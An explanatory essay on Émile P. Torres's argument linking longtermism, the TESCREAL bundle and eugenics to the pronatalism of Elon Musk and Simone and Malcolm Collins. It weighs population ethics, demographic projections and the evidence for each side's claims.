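# Émile P. Torres and the pronatalists: the dispute over longtermism, TESCREAL and eugenics

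## Who is arguing, and what the terms mean

Émile P. Torres is an American philosopher and historian who has argued since 2022 that Elon Musk's alarm about falling birth rates stems from longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Torres has since criticized Simone and Malcolm Collins, a married couple who campaign for larger families, on similar grounds. Torres argues that this new pronatalism, longtermism and several other ideologies popular in Silicon Valley are related, and that all descend from eugenics, the project of improving a population's heredity. The Collinses, other pronatalists and some effective altruists reject some or all of this argument.

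The dispute mixes three questions: whether longtermism favours more births, whether the pronatalism of Musk and the Collinses is eugenic, and whether the people involved form one movement. Answering yes to one does not require answering yes to the others. A philosopher might think that extra happy lives make the world better without caring whose children they are or belonging to any movement. Someone else might call the Collinses eugenicists and think that longtermism has nothing to do with it.

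### The people

Torres, who uses the pronoun "they", identified as a longtermist "until 2019 or so" and deeply regrets it, according to their Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. In 2017 they published an introduction to existential risk, the study of threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and they had earlier written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. By 2021 they were criticizing longtermism in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, which traced some remarks by Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of Skype, both to longtermism and to the safety that great wealth can buy. Torres later offered longtermism as the explanation for Musk's public remarks too. They do not campaign against having children, and in *Highway to Hell*, a Population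 Balance podcast interview, they said they would be "mortified" if anyone took them to be judging parents.

Simone and Malcolm Collins founded Pronatalist.org and host *Based Camp*, a podcast about sexuality, subcultures, dating, philosophy and politics. They introduce themselves there as a neuroscientist and a marketer who became entrepreneurs and authors, "widely known (if infamous)". They fear that low birth rates in developed countries will extinguish cultures, break economies and eventually bring down civilisation. Business Insider reported their calculation that if each of their descendants has at least eight children for eleven generations, the family will outnumber the present human population. The arithmetic is correct, since eight to the eleventh power is about 8.6 billion, but it assumes that no two descendants have children with each other.

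Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX and a founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, has contributed mostly short public remarks. In late August 2022, as Fortune (2022) reported, he tweeted that population collapse was "a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming". In December 2023 he told a right-wing festival in Rome that the world's population would fall to a tenth of its size within three generations, and that the birth rate was perhaps half the replacement rate. Slobodian (2024), in *Elon Musk wants us to have more children*, answered that forecasters expect a rise to ten billion and that the global birth rate is above replacement. Musk's two figures are roughly consistent, since a population that halves with each generation falls to an eighth after three, but the birth rate he gave is wrong for the world as a whole.

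### Pronatalism, effective altruism and longtermism

Pronatalism is the view that birth rates should be higher, and the word also covers campaigns and policies to raise them. The usual benchmark is the replacement rate, about 2.1 births per woman in rich countries, at which a population without migration stays the same size. The definition leaves open whose births should rise and by what means. Many pronatalists base their arguments on traditional religion. Musk and the Collinses are techno-futurist pronatalists, who base theirs on technology, space settlement and the survival of civilisation. There are also progressive versions. *Are Children the Future*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), argues for liberal family policy on longtermist premises, and notes that critics had blamed Musk's conservative pronatalism on effective altruists and longtermists.

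Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Torres fairly explains its starting point in *Longtermism and Eugenics*, a primer published in Truthdig. If one charity can save a hundred lives with $10,000 and another can save one, a donor who cares about lives should want to know which is which. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord took up that question in the 2000s. One of their less obvious answers was "earning to give", the advice that some people should take a very well-paid job, even an objectionable one, and donate the income. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the most famous person to follow this advice.

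Longtermism grew out of EA when some effective altruists thought about how many people might live in the future. About 117 billion humans have lived so far. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated that the universe could hold 10<sup>58</sup> people if most of them were digital minds in computer simulations. A donor who wants to help as many people as possible may conclude that nearly all the people they could help will live in the future.

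Moderate longtermism holds that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, while strong longtermism, which Torres calls radical, holds that nothing matters more. Suppose a foundation must choose between malaria nets and research against an engineered plague that might one day end civilisation. A moderate longtermist would insist on seriously considering the plague research but might still buy the nets. A strong longtermist would choose whichever does more to improve the centuries and millennia ahead. MacAskill defended the moderate form in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Torres suspects that he did so for marketing reasons, citing a Vox reporter's account that MacAskill thinks the strong form is "probably right".

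Torres has not always defined longtermism so neutrally. In *Understanding "longtermism"*, Torres (2022) called it "a quasi-religious worldview, influenced by transhumanism and utilitarian ethics", on which one of our most important duties is to ensure that as many future digital people as possible come into existence. That is a much more specific doctrine than either form in the primer. Someone can give the far future great weight and want it to go better for whoever lives in it without wanting more people to live in it. Starting from the 2022 definition therefore means assuming that longtermists want more people, which is one of the points in dispute.

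### The seven parts of TESCREAL

Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while writing a paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. The acronym stands for seven ideologies, roughly in the order they appeared, and Torres discusses each in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

Transhumanism, the first term in the acronym, is the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves. Torres regards it as the backbone of the rest. Critics and defenders describe it in much the same terms. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a reply to Torres and Gebru, mentions indefinitely long lives, new senses such as echolocation, and mathematical skill to rival John von Neumann's; Torres mentions immortality, very high IQs and echolocation too. Extropianism, a libertarian movement active from the late 1980s, was the first organised form of transhumanism,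 and Torres concedes that it is now mostly defunct. Singularitarians expect a "Singularity", a point at which technological change outruns human understanding, perhaps because an AI has begun to improve itself. They think it will help bring about a future of abundance. Modern cosmism comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who in his manifesto looks forward to humans merging with machines, uploading their minds and eventually re-engineering spacetime.

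The R stands for rationalism, which here means the community around the website LessWrong and has little to do with the philosophy of Descartes. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the site in 2009 for people who want to reason better and make fewer predictable mistakes. The final letters, EA and L, stand for effective altruism and longtermism.

Torres defines "TESCREAList" in two ways in the same column. Near the start, it means "someone who endorses most or all of this bundle". Further on, it means "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies", with Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Musk, Bankman-Fried and Sam Altman of OpenAI as examples. An effective altruist who pays for malaria nets and reads LessWrong meets the second definition but not the first. Much of the quarrel over whether pronatalists belong in the bundle depends on which definition is used.

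### The dispute since 2022

In Salon's *Elon Musk, Twitter and the future*, published on 30 April 2022, Torres argued that longtermism explained Musk's bid for Twitter better than any rival account. They argued that it also explained his plans for a Mars colony, his interest in brain implants and his fear of "population collapse". Musk had said that if there were too few people for Earth, there would certainly be too few for Mars, and Torres took Mars to be a stepping stone to a universe full of people. Torres also cited Musk's donations to the Future of Life Institute and to Bostrom's institute, but qualified the attribution with "so far as I can tell".

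On 17 July, Torres added evidence in Salon's *How Elon Musk sees the future* (2022). Musk had tweeted on 24 May that richer people have fewer children. The same day, he retweeted a post about "Astronomical Waste", a paper in which Bostrom argues that vast numbers of possible lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. (The original poster, not Musk, called it likely the most important paper ever written.) Torres then turned to an older paper in which Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", a decline in inherited ability, among the risks to humanity. Torres thus links Musk to eugenics through Bostrom, and acknowledged that Musk had not spoken of "less desirable people" outbreeding others. Neither column names the Collinses.

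A third Salon column, published on 20 August, was about Bostrom and the community that longtermism came from. That month Musk called MacAskill's new book "a close match for my philosophy", which is stronger evidence of his sympathy with longtermism than a retweet.

The Collinses enter the story in November 2022, in a Business Insider article on pronatalism among the technology rich. FTX had just collapsed, and Simone Collins told the reporter by text message that this gave her own pronatalist "faction" a far better chance of becoming dominant within effective altruism (EA). The article also quotes Torres, who later criticized the couple, but neither side is quoted talking about the other. Torres's remark was about longtermism, an offshoot of EA: "The longtermist view itself implies that really, people in rich countries matter more."

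Torres made the charge of eugenics at length in 2023, in a Truthdig series, *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (Torres, 2023). In the first column, on 23 January, Torres started from a racist email that Bostrom had sent in 1996 and described longtermism as "eugenics on steroids". The column briefly mentions underpopulation as one of Musk's big worries. Neither this column nor the primer names the Collinses. The column on the acronym appeared on 15 June, and the journal *First Monday* published Torres's paper with Gebru in April 2024. "The TESCREAL bundle" mainly criticises the race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people in every area.

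Truthdig was still publishing Torres's columns in October 2025. Earlier that year, Torres had started a podcast, *Dystopia Now*, with the comedian Kate Willett. In *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, Midlane (2025) asked why, and Torres answered "To destroy the TESCREAL movement!" before admitting that this was "a bit too grandiose". The episode of 8 August 2025, *Simone and Malcolm Collins*, subtitled "TESCREAL Parents" (Willett and Torres, 2025), was mostly about the Collinses. According to the episode notes, it covers the couple's secular religion, their runs for office and their use of AI in bringing up children.

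### How far the two sides answer each other

Torres had already discussed the Collinses by name in the Population Balance interview, which dates from late 2023 or the first half of 2024. The interviewer, whose organisation opposes pronatalism on ecological grounds, raised them first, and Torres replied, "Talk about hubris." Torres then said, with the caveat "if I remember correctly", that the couple's organisation had received hundreds of thousands of dollars from leading figures in the longtermist, EA and transhumanist world, such as Tallinn. Torres had also read an interview in which the couple said that even ideology is genetic to a significant degree, and objected that plenty of Germans with Nazi grandparents are not Nazis. This is a good reply to someone who thinks genes fix a person's politics, but it doesn't answer the weaker claim of partial influence that Torres had just attributed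 to the Collinses.

Effective altruists have answered Torres directly. One responded to two of Torres's early essays in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, posted on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and complained that Torres "misportrays" longtermism. Brennan also responds to Torres and Gebru by name, discussing whether their acronym, TESCREAL, is informative.

The Collinses appear not to have published a reply that names Torres, though a passing mention in the many hours of *Based Camp* would be easy to miss. They have made their comments on eugenics, genes and effective altruism to reporters and to their own listeners. Torres developed the argument in print against Musk, Bostrom and MacAskill, and applied it to the Collinses mainly in conversation. Readers comparing the two sides therefore have to infer some of the connections, and a point against Bostrom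 may not apply to the Collinses.

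## Does longtermism favour higher birth rates?

Written out in full, the argument from longtermism to larger families would go something like this:

1. Possible future people count morally.
2. A world with more good lives in it is better.
3. So people alive now should have more children.

The total view in population ethics ranks worlds by the sum of well-being they contain, so it implies that an extra happy child improves the world, other things being equal. But longtermism doesn't require the total view, and even those who hold that view need several further assumptions to reach a recommendation about family size.

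### Do extra lives make the world better?

In *The Population Panic, Then and Now*, DuBoff discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit using the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where a child steps on it a century later. The child did not exist when the glass was left, but this does not excuse the person who left it. DuBoff adds that the same concern for future people can be a reason not to have a child, if one fears the worst about the climate.

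In this sense Torres also thinks that future people count. The argument for more births needs the stronger claim that value is lost when a happy person is never born. In *A Harmful Idea*, a reply to the effective altruist Avital Balwit, who had responded on the EA Forum to their early essays, Torres complained that longtermists slide from the weaker claim to the stronger. Torres imagines that Joey hides a bomb that will kill a million people in a thousand years, while Suzy invents something that will prevent a million people from being born then. Torres thinks the two losses are nothing alike, but anyone who only adds up well-being must count them as equal.

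The total view has another well-known problem. Ten billion people with very good lives, at eighty units of well-being each, have a total of 800 billion units. A trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at one unit each, have a larger total, so the view ranks that outcome as better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. In 2021, MacAskill and 28 others signed a statement that the problem should not constrain policy proposals, and Slobodian takes them to have abandoned the trade-off between quality and quantity altogether. That reading goes too far, because someone can deny that an awkward implication is decisive against a theory without accepting the theory.

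Beckstead's philosophy dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), describes two main ways of departing from the total view. One is to change how lives add up, for instance by ranking worlds by average well-being, and the other is to restrict whose lives go into the sum, as person-affecting views do. On person-affecting views, nobody loses anything by never being born, so failing to create a happy person does not make the world worse. Beckstead rejects these views, but admits that if they are right, his argument for the importance of shaping the far future fails.

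Mogensen argues in *What does the future ask of us?* that, given some further assumptions, the long-run future can be overwhelmingly important even on the common intuition that there is no moral reason to make happy people but a strong reason not to make miserable ones. A tyranny that lasted a million years, for example, would contain a great many miserable lives, and someone could devote a career to preventing it without wanting the population to grow. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill say in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that their conclusion follows from a broad range of moral views and does not assume consequentialism.

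Torres replies that the paper's argument relies mostly on the total view, and quotes another philosopher as saying that the simplest argument for the long-term future is a utilitarian one. That is true, but there are other arguments. In the same reply, Torres even says they would call themselves a longtermist, of a different sort from Bostrom, though they later deny being one.

### How much would extra births add?

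Under the Collinses' plan of eight children each for eleven generations, the fifth generation would have 32,768 members, the tenth about 1.07 billion and the eleventh about 8.6 billion. Most of the growth would therefore come in the last generation, which would be born around 2320 if each generation takes thirty years.

The calculation requires every line of descent to keep having eight children per couple for eleven generations. With an average of four children, the eleventh generation would have about 4.2 million members, and with an average of two, 2,048. The calculation also assumes that descendants never have children with each other, since such a couple would have eight children where it counts sixteen. By the tenth generation, the family would need more than a billion unrelated partners. Slobodian reports MacAskill's point that high fertility would need a subculture that values it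 for its own sake, and notes that birth rates have fallen even among Mormons.

The plan also fits oddly with the total view, under which it doesn't matter whose descendants the happy people are. Malcolm Collins told Business Insider that if the couple succeeded, "we could set the future of our species". That is an ambition for influence, which a family could achieve even while the world's population was falling.

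Longtermists who do care about totals usually have much larger numbers in mind. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, at about 10<sup>13</sup>. He assumes that advanced engineering could draw 10<sup>42</sup> computing operations per second from each star, and that a human brain performs about 10<sup>17</sup>. On these figures, the supercluster could support 10<sup>38</sup> simulated people. Bostrom concludes that roughly that many potential lives are lost for each century that settling the supercluster is delayed.

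A billion extra births is one part in 10<sup>29</sup> of that figure. On Bostrom's accounting, settling the supercluster a billionth of a billionth of a second sooner would do more good than those births. His cautious estimate is 10<sup>23</sup> people, based on ten billion per star and no simulated minds. A billion births is still only one part in 10<sup>14</sup> of that.

The number of people that a settled supercluster could hold depends on its stars, so it would be the same whether eight or nine billion people were alive when settlement began. The extra billion and their descendants might fill the space sooner, but Bostrom argues that speed hardly matters. Galaxies last for billions of years, so by his reasoning cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. If he is right, births today matter mainly through their effect on humanity's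 chances of surviving and, much less, on the pace of progress.

Some longtermists think this arithmetic assumes too many future people. Slobodian describes a working paper, "With a Whimper", from a Texas research group funded by Musk's foundation. The paper warns that there may not be many future humans. If people never leave Earth and their numbers dwindle, a billion births is a large share of everyone still to come. But a total utilitarian who gave Bostrom's scenario a one-in-a-million chance would expect 10<sup>32</sup> lives from it, and a billion births would again be negligible by comparison.

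### MacAskill's argument and the warnings of collapse

MacAskill's case in *What We Owe the Future* does rest on survival and progress, and Genealogies of Modernity's *The (Newest) Population Problem* summarises it. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and MacAskill estimates that each doubling of technological advancement takes about four times the research effort of the one before. Keeping up the pace therefore takes more and more researchers, but a shrinking population would eventually supply fewer. MacAskill worries that such stagnation makes extinction or collapse more likely. He compares civilisation to a climber on a sheer cliff, who will tire and fall if the climb stops. For example, a society that stalled while it still depended on fossil fuels would go on heating the planet without the means to stop.

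A simple example shows why a shrinking number of researchers is so much worse than a constant number. Suppose the present generation's research produces one doubling, each later doubling takes four times as much research as the last, and each generation of researchers is four-fifths the size of the one before. All research from now on would then add up to five times the present generation's, since 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on approaches 5. The first two doublings would need all of it, so there would never be a third. With a constant number of researchers, the third doubling would still happen, though it would take sixteen generations.

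The argument has gaps. A smaller population could put a larger share of its people into research, and many people who would once have had no chance of a scientific career now have one. It also assumes that the researchers are human. If machines can do the work, fewer births need not slow it. And MacAskill has never explicitly endorsed pronatalism, although he does list having children among the ways a person can make a difference. (He also suggests cloning or genetic selection of brilliant scientists, which bears on the charge of eugenics.)

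Musk and the Collinses warn of quicker, less specific harms. The Collinses predict broken economies and vanished cultures. Musk told his audience in Rome that people would "disappear" unless the birth rate at least kept the population constant. He has also argued, according to DuBoff, that only parents have a stake in the future. No longtermist argument relies on that claim, since longtermism means caring about strangers in the distant future.

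The world's population is still growing. The United Nations' 2024 projections, reported in IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, show a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, with fertility now at 2.3 births per woman. The more recent *Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) estimates that global fertility has dropped to about 2.2 or lower and is probably below replacement for the first time in history. (The replacement rate for the whole world is a little above the 2.1 of rich countries, because more children die young.) It projects a peak of 9.0 billion in 2056. Slobodian's correction of Musk on this point may therefore be out of date, though Musk's own figure is still far too low.

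Few projections go beyond 2100, but one described in IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) runs to 2300. In its central scenario, women eventually have an average of 1.75 children, and the population falls to about 4.2 billion. The lowest scenarios end near one billion. That is close to the tenth of today's population that Musk predicted, but the fall takes almost three centuries rather than three generations. The highest scenario ends above 15 billion.

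An article in The Conversation replied to the pronatalists that demographers do not predict a collapse. That is fair for this century, but Musk is right that a population that stays below replacement forever will eventually disappear. At 1.75 children per woman, a fall from 4.2 billion people to a million would take well over a thousand years, so there would be time to respond.

The recent decline also fits badly with the Collinses' focus on developed countries. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that it is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. They used data on 236 countries since 1950 to separate a worldwide trend from each country's own, and found that 219 of the national trends were falling and none was levelling off.

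### Do people in rich countries matter more?

MacAskill values extra people partly for the research they might do, and some people are better placed to do research than others. Torres says that on the longtermist view "people in rich countries matter more", a remark based on a passage in Beckstead's dissertation. Beckstead observes that curing a child's blindness helps the child but also has further effects through everyone the child goes on to affect, and that over a long enough time these could outweigh the benefit to the child. Richer countries have more innovation and more productive workers, so it seemed more plausible to him that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal".

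Torres used these lines in Current Affairs to argue that longtermism could support white supremacy. They say they reached this conclusion after showing the chapter to a specialist on white supremacy. Balwit called this an egregious example of selective quotation. The lines come from a dissertation of almost two hundred pages on another subject. Beckstead does not think that a rich person's life is worth more in itself, and "other things being equal" is a large qualification because a donation goes so much further in poor countries. While writing the dissertation, he had a student income of about $20,000 a year and was giving thousands of dollars to fight global poverty.

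Torres answered that they were criticizing the idea, not Beckstead's donations. They argued that a theory is flawed if it implies we should care more about people in rich countries, even if there happen to be practical reasons not to act on that implication. They compared such a theory to one that permits killing babies in principle and forbids it only because of the circumstances.

Balwit's defence of Beckstead's character is convincing but beside the point, as Torres says. But Torres's word "implies" is too strong. Longtermism leads to the claim about rich countries only if one also assumes that the effects of ordinary good deeds last for a very long time, are mostly good, and are larger in rich countries. Beckstead wrote in the same section that no one knows how far such effects reach or how positive they are. A longtermist who thinks they fade within a century has no reason to prefer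 saving lives in rich countries. If saving a life costs a hundred times more in a rich country, even a longtermist who accepts all three assumptions should fund saving lives in poor countries, unless the lasting effects of saving a life are a hundred times greater in rich ones.

The passage is about saving lives, and Beckstead draws no conclusion from it about births, but the same reasoning would apply to them. Anyone who wants more children because of what those children will invent has a motive to ask which children will invent the most, and Torres is right to find that worrying.

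### Is it worth the money?

Many effective altruists who accept that extra lives are good still doubt that raising birth rates is a priority. One of them, prompted by a podcast interview with the Collinses, compared the cost of saving lives with the cost of increasing births. On the total view, creating a person who lives to 73 does about as much good as saving a baby who will live as long. Charities could save a life for around $3,100, while subsidies cost about $300,000 for each additional birth, nearly a hundred times as much. Changing regulations might be cheaper. By one estimate, American car-seat rules prevent 8,000 births a year. At $3,100 each, those births would be worth about $25 million, though this ignores any children the seats save. The writer also thought the difference between nine and eleven billion people in 2100 mattered far less than the risk of extinction.

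A regular listener to the Collinses' podcast, who had been strongly pronatalist, raises another objection. Most people eat meat, so each additional person could cause years of animal suffering on farms, perhaps hundreds of years depending on diet. If animals' well-being counts, an extra happy human may lower total well-being. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants more births for the sake of the lives themselves. It has less force against MacAskill's argument, because a longtermist can reply that the animals, like a billion births on Bostrom's numbers, are few compared with the future lives at stake. Beckstead reasons this way about factory farming, which he came to think less important because ending it would do little to shape the far future.

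A longtermist may also have no view on birth rates. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard arguments establish only a modest form of longtermism, under which there may be just a few good ways to improve the far future. Only a more ambitious form makes the far future decisive in nearly every choice, including how many children to have.

In his IEET essay, James Hughes favours more births, but he gives less weight to later benefits, and none from 2100, because he thinks nobody can foresee what will help people in the twenty-second century. If only people now alive count, a benefit that arrives by 2035 is worth six times the same benefit in 2080. His remaining concern is ageing societies with too few workers, and he proposes child allowances, parental leave and free childcare, healthcare and university. He rules out any limit on reproductive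 freedom and any preference for one's own descendants. He concedes that financial incentives have had only marginal effects so far, but believes that no country has yet offered enough.

Hughes shows that pronatalism can be feminist and social-democratic. He is less successful in showing that it can rest on longtermism, because he gives no weight to anything after 2100, and longtermism requires giving weight to the distant future. His case for pronatalism is persuasive without Bostrom's arguments.

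### Extinction without violence

Balwit asked readers to imagine that everyone on Earth turned out to be sterile. People who wanted children would suffer, she wrote, but there would be some further badness in no one being left to enjoy music or laugh at a joke. Torres replied, "No, there wouldn't." Torres described a hypothetical person, Jack, who could have been born two decades ago but never will be, and asked whether anyone should mourn him as we mourn the victims of a war.

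On this view, extinction is bad only because of the harm it does to people who actually live. Extinction by nuclear war would be terrible because of what the war would do to people. If humanity died out because each generation chose to have fewer children, the only harm would be losses such as those of the last old people, who would have nobody to look after them.

The example of Jack is less decisive than Torres suggests. Nobody grieves for him, but a defender of the total view can agree that grief would be absurd and still hold that a world with Jack in it would have been slightly better. Person-affecting views also face an old difficulty. Most people think it wrong to create a child who will know nothing but pain, although that child, too, would otherwise never have existed. If the child's misery counts against creating it, defenders of these views need to explain why another child's happiness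 doesn't count in favour. Torres says they know the problems with person-affecting views.

This disagreement explains much of Torres's dispute with longtermists such as Bostrom and Beckstead, who think extinction would be bad mainly because trillions of future people would never be born. It explains much less of the dispute with Musk and the Collinses, who warn mostly about harm to people who will exist, in economies that no longer work and cultures that are dying out. Torres's view gives full weight to such harms. Whether they are likely is a question for economists and demographers, and Torres could come to share the worry without seeing it as a loss when a possible person is never born.

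## Is the pronatalism of Musk and the Collinses a form of eugenics?

Malcolm Collins says it is not. In an email to the British anti-fascist group HOPE not hate, he defined eugenics as an attempt by the state or a social group "to force genetic choices on an entire population". Torres uses the word much more broadly, and it may cover a couple choosing among their own IVF embryos. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the word means and partly about what Musk and the Collinses want.

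### Four senses of the word

The best-known sense of "eugenics" is coercion by the state. According to Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics*, California sterilised some 20,000 people against their will in the twentieth century, and the Nazis sterilised over 400,000 and murdered another 300,000. Democracies continued forced sterilisation after the war. Sweden stopped only in 1975, and Japan repealed its sterilisation law in 1996.

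A milder kind of eugenics, selective encouragement, means urging people with supposedly good heredity to have more children. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, essentially proposed this, and Americans later held "fitter family" contests in the same spirit.

Liberal eugenics leaves the choice to parents. A couple who have five embryos and implant the one with the lowest predicted risk of diabetes are practising it, whether or not they care about anyone else's children. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, calls the current version "free market eugenics" because consumer demand, not the state, drives it.

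Finally, people often call someone a eugenicist for believing that there are inherited differences in intelligence or character between races. Someone could believe this without wanting to change who has children, but the belief lay behind many eugenic laws, including bans on interracial marriage.

Malcolm Collins's definition of eugenics covers only coercion. Galton would not count as a eugenicist under it, so it is surely too narrow. A definition can also be too broad. *Most people endorse some form of eugenics*, an EA Forum post, concludes that "we are all eugenicists", though inconsistent ones. If that is right, calling the Collinses eugenicists is hardly a criticism.

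### Torres's case against the longtermists

Torres's 2023 series is mostly about longtermists, and part of its argument concerns where their ideas came from. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Decades earlier he had told the society, in a lecture published as *Eugenics and Society*, that eugenics would "inevitably become part of the religion of the future".

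Huxley was certainly a eugenicist, but he was no pronatalist. In his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, he calls for "quality of people, not mere quantity" and for a policy to stop population growth from wrecking hopes of a better world. The call for quality sounds eugenic, but limiting population growth is the opposite of what Musk wants. Torres's Truthdig primer joins a quotation from this essay to two phrases about heredity and "genetic change" that are not in it. Huxley may have used them elsewhere. In the essay he recommends education, pleasanter towns and spiritual development, and proposes no genetic measures.

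In a 1996 email to a mailing list of extropians, Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student, wrote that black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear the remark. In January 2023, after learning that someone was going through the list's archives, he published *Apology for an Old Email*. He repudiated the email completely and said it had not accurately represented his views even at the time. He blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and healthcare for some differences in cognitive capacity, but left it to people with more relevant knowledge to say whether genes also contribute to differences between groups.

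Torres concludes in Truthdig that Bostrom probably still believes what he wrote. That doesn't follow from his declining to answer, though the question is an odd one to leave open in an apology for that email. Torres also says the email expressed "exactly" the view of Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, who, according to Torres, thinks the gap is genetic. The passage Torres quotes is about average IQ and gives no cause for the gap. Oxford University investigated, and told Bostrom in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere.

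Bostrom wrote that he does not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but he favours "wide parental choice" in genetic screening, including for some enhancements. He thus rejects coercion and accepts much of what bioethicists call liberal eugenics.

Torres also relies on a passage about "dysgenic pressures" in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom observed that in some places people of high intellectual achievement have fewer children, and that over a long period we might evolve into "a less brainy but more fertile species". Torres stops quoting there. In the next sentence, which begins with "However", Bostrom pointed out that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century (the Flynn effect), although it was unsettled whether people had really become more capable. He added that genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes associated with intelligence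 and health. He also thought natural evolution was so slow that other developments would make the issue "moot" anyway.

Bostrom also put dysgenic pressures among the "crunches", in which humanity survives but its development stops for good. He thought crunches much less likely than sudden disasters, and ranked dysgenic pressures third among the four specific ones he named. In the full passage, he mentions the danger and then explains why he isn't very worried about it. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* had already accused Torres of leaving out important context when quoting Bostrom, and the complaint is fair here too.

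The missing lines don't clear Bostrom entirely, though. He is unworried partly because he thinks parents will be able to select their children's genes, which is liberal eugenics again. He also repeated the point about IQ and fertility in a 2017 chapter with his colleague Anders Sandberg, citing three papers from the 1970s and 1980s. Torres looked them up and found that one argued that earlier studies had missed the effect partly because they left out people who were not white. Citing a paper doesn't mean agreeing with all of it, but Torres is right to ask why anyone writing in 2017 would rely on these.

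Another of Torres's examples is MacAskill's suggestion that cloning scientists of Einstein's ability, or engineering people to be better researchers, could make up for a shrinking population. This does treat some people's genes as more useful than others'. But MacAskill offers it as a substitute for births, so if it worked he would have less reason to want large families. He also says that sentient machines could do the research, an alternative that a traditional eugenicist would be unlikely to accept.

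### Musk and *Idiocracy*

The evidence that Musk's pronatalism is eugenic is thin. Business Insider reported that he had tweeted about *Idiocracy*, a film in which intelligent people stop having children and the unintelligent take over the earth. HOPE not hate's *Breed or Die* quotes him as saying that it is "probably bad" if smart people have fewer children with each generation. These remarks show that he worries about dysgenic decline, but not that he wants to do anything about it other than raise birth rates generally, which is what he usually asks for in public.

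An anonymous source who had worked closely with Musk for several years told Business Insider that Musk was very serious about the idea that "your wealth is directly linked to your IQ", and that he urged "all the rich men he knew" to have as many children as possible. If that is accurate, it is selective encouragement much as Galton imagined it, with wealth as the test of fitness. The advice alone would prove little, since a billionaire who wanted everyone to have more children would naturally say so to his rich friends. The remark about IQ makes the advice look eugenic, but only this one source reports it.

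### The Collinses on intelligence and heredity

The Collinses are much more open. They froze their embryos in 2018, and for their third and fourth children they used a service that ranks embryos by polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. HOPE not hate reports that they considered the risk of diseases such as cancer but put IQ first. Malcolm Collins said they would never pick a child "less privileged in IQ than either of us". This is liberal eugenics, a term that Jonathan Anomaly, who advocates such screening, uses himself. The Collinses object to the label but don't dispute the description.

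A parent can choose a child's genes without having a view about the population's, but Malcolm Collins has one. He told HOPE not hate that humans had been undergoing "dysgenic selection" since most infants began to survive. In an August 2024 podcast, he said that "the dumb ones" would make up more and more of the population and would elect governments that got in the way of geniuses.

His evidence is poor. He cited a finding that the average IQ of American university students had fallen by 0.2 points a year since the middle of the last century. But about 10% of young people went to university in 1940, and about 60% go today. If universities had always admitted strictly by IQ, the average student's IQ would have fallen from about 126, the mean of the top tenth, to about 110, the mean of the top 60%, without any change in the population. That drop of roughly 17 points equals a fall of 0.2 points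 a year from 1939 to 2022. Real admissions are not so strict, but the study likewise called the decline a necessary consequence of wider access. The geneticist Adam Rutherford told HOPE not hate that he had seen no meaningful data showing that dysgenic decline is happening.

The couple also worry about the inheritance of values. In *Demographic Collapse*, a post on the EA Forum, they cite twin research for the claim that genes influence about 40% of a person's political affiliation. They admit that this means little for any individual, but think it matters over generations. Suppose a strict religious family has ten children and eight of them leave the faith. The eight have few children of their own, while the two who stay have ten each. If the disposition to stay is partly inherited, a larger share of each generation will stay, and genes that favour openness to outside ideas will become rarer.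 From an analysis of survey data that they paid for, the Collinses concluded that future Americans would be more tribal, dogmatic and drawn to hierarchy, and they wrote that America was heading for an "ISIS-ocracy" rather than an Idiocracy.

This argument has the same structure as the old fear of dysgenic decline, with tolerance in place of intelligence. The remedy is similar too, since people with the threatened values are supposed to have large families. Saving gay rights and women's equality is a strange aim for eugenics, but whose children are wanted still depends partly on genetics. The argument also has an obvious weakness, which is that acceptance of gay people grew within a few decades, far too quickly for genes to have caused it. The Collinses themselves credit the internet, education, travel and television. If culture can change that fast, a slow change in gene frequencies probably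 won't determine whether tolerance survives.

### What the couple told an undercover reporter

HOPE not hate's reporter spoke to the Collinses on a video call in September 2023 and met them in London for lunch in October and dinner in November. On the call, Malcolm Collins said they assured journalists that their campaign wasn't just for the elites, but "in truth, we do target the elites unfortunately". He later said by email that he had been talking about marketing, which they aimed at elites because ideas spread downwards from them, and that he disliked this.

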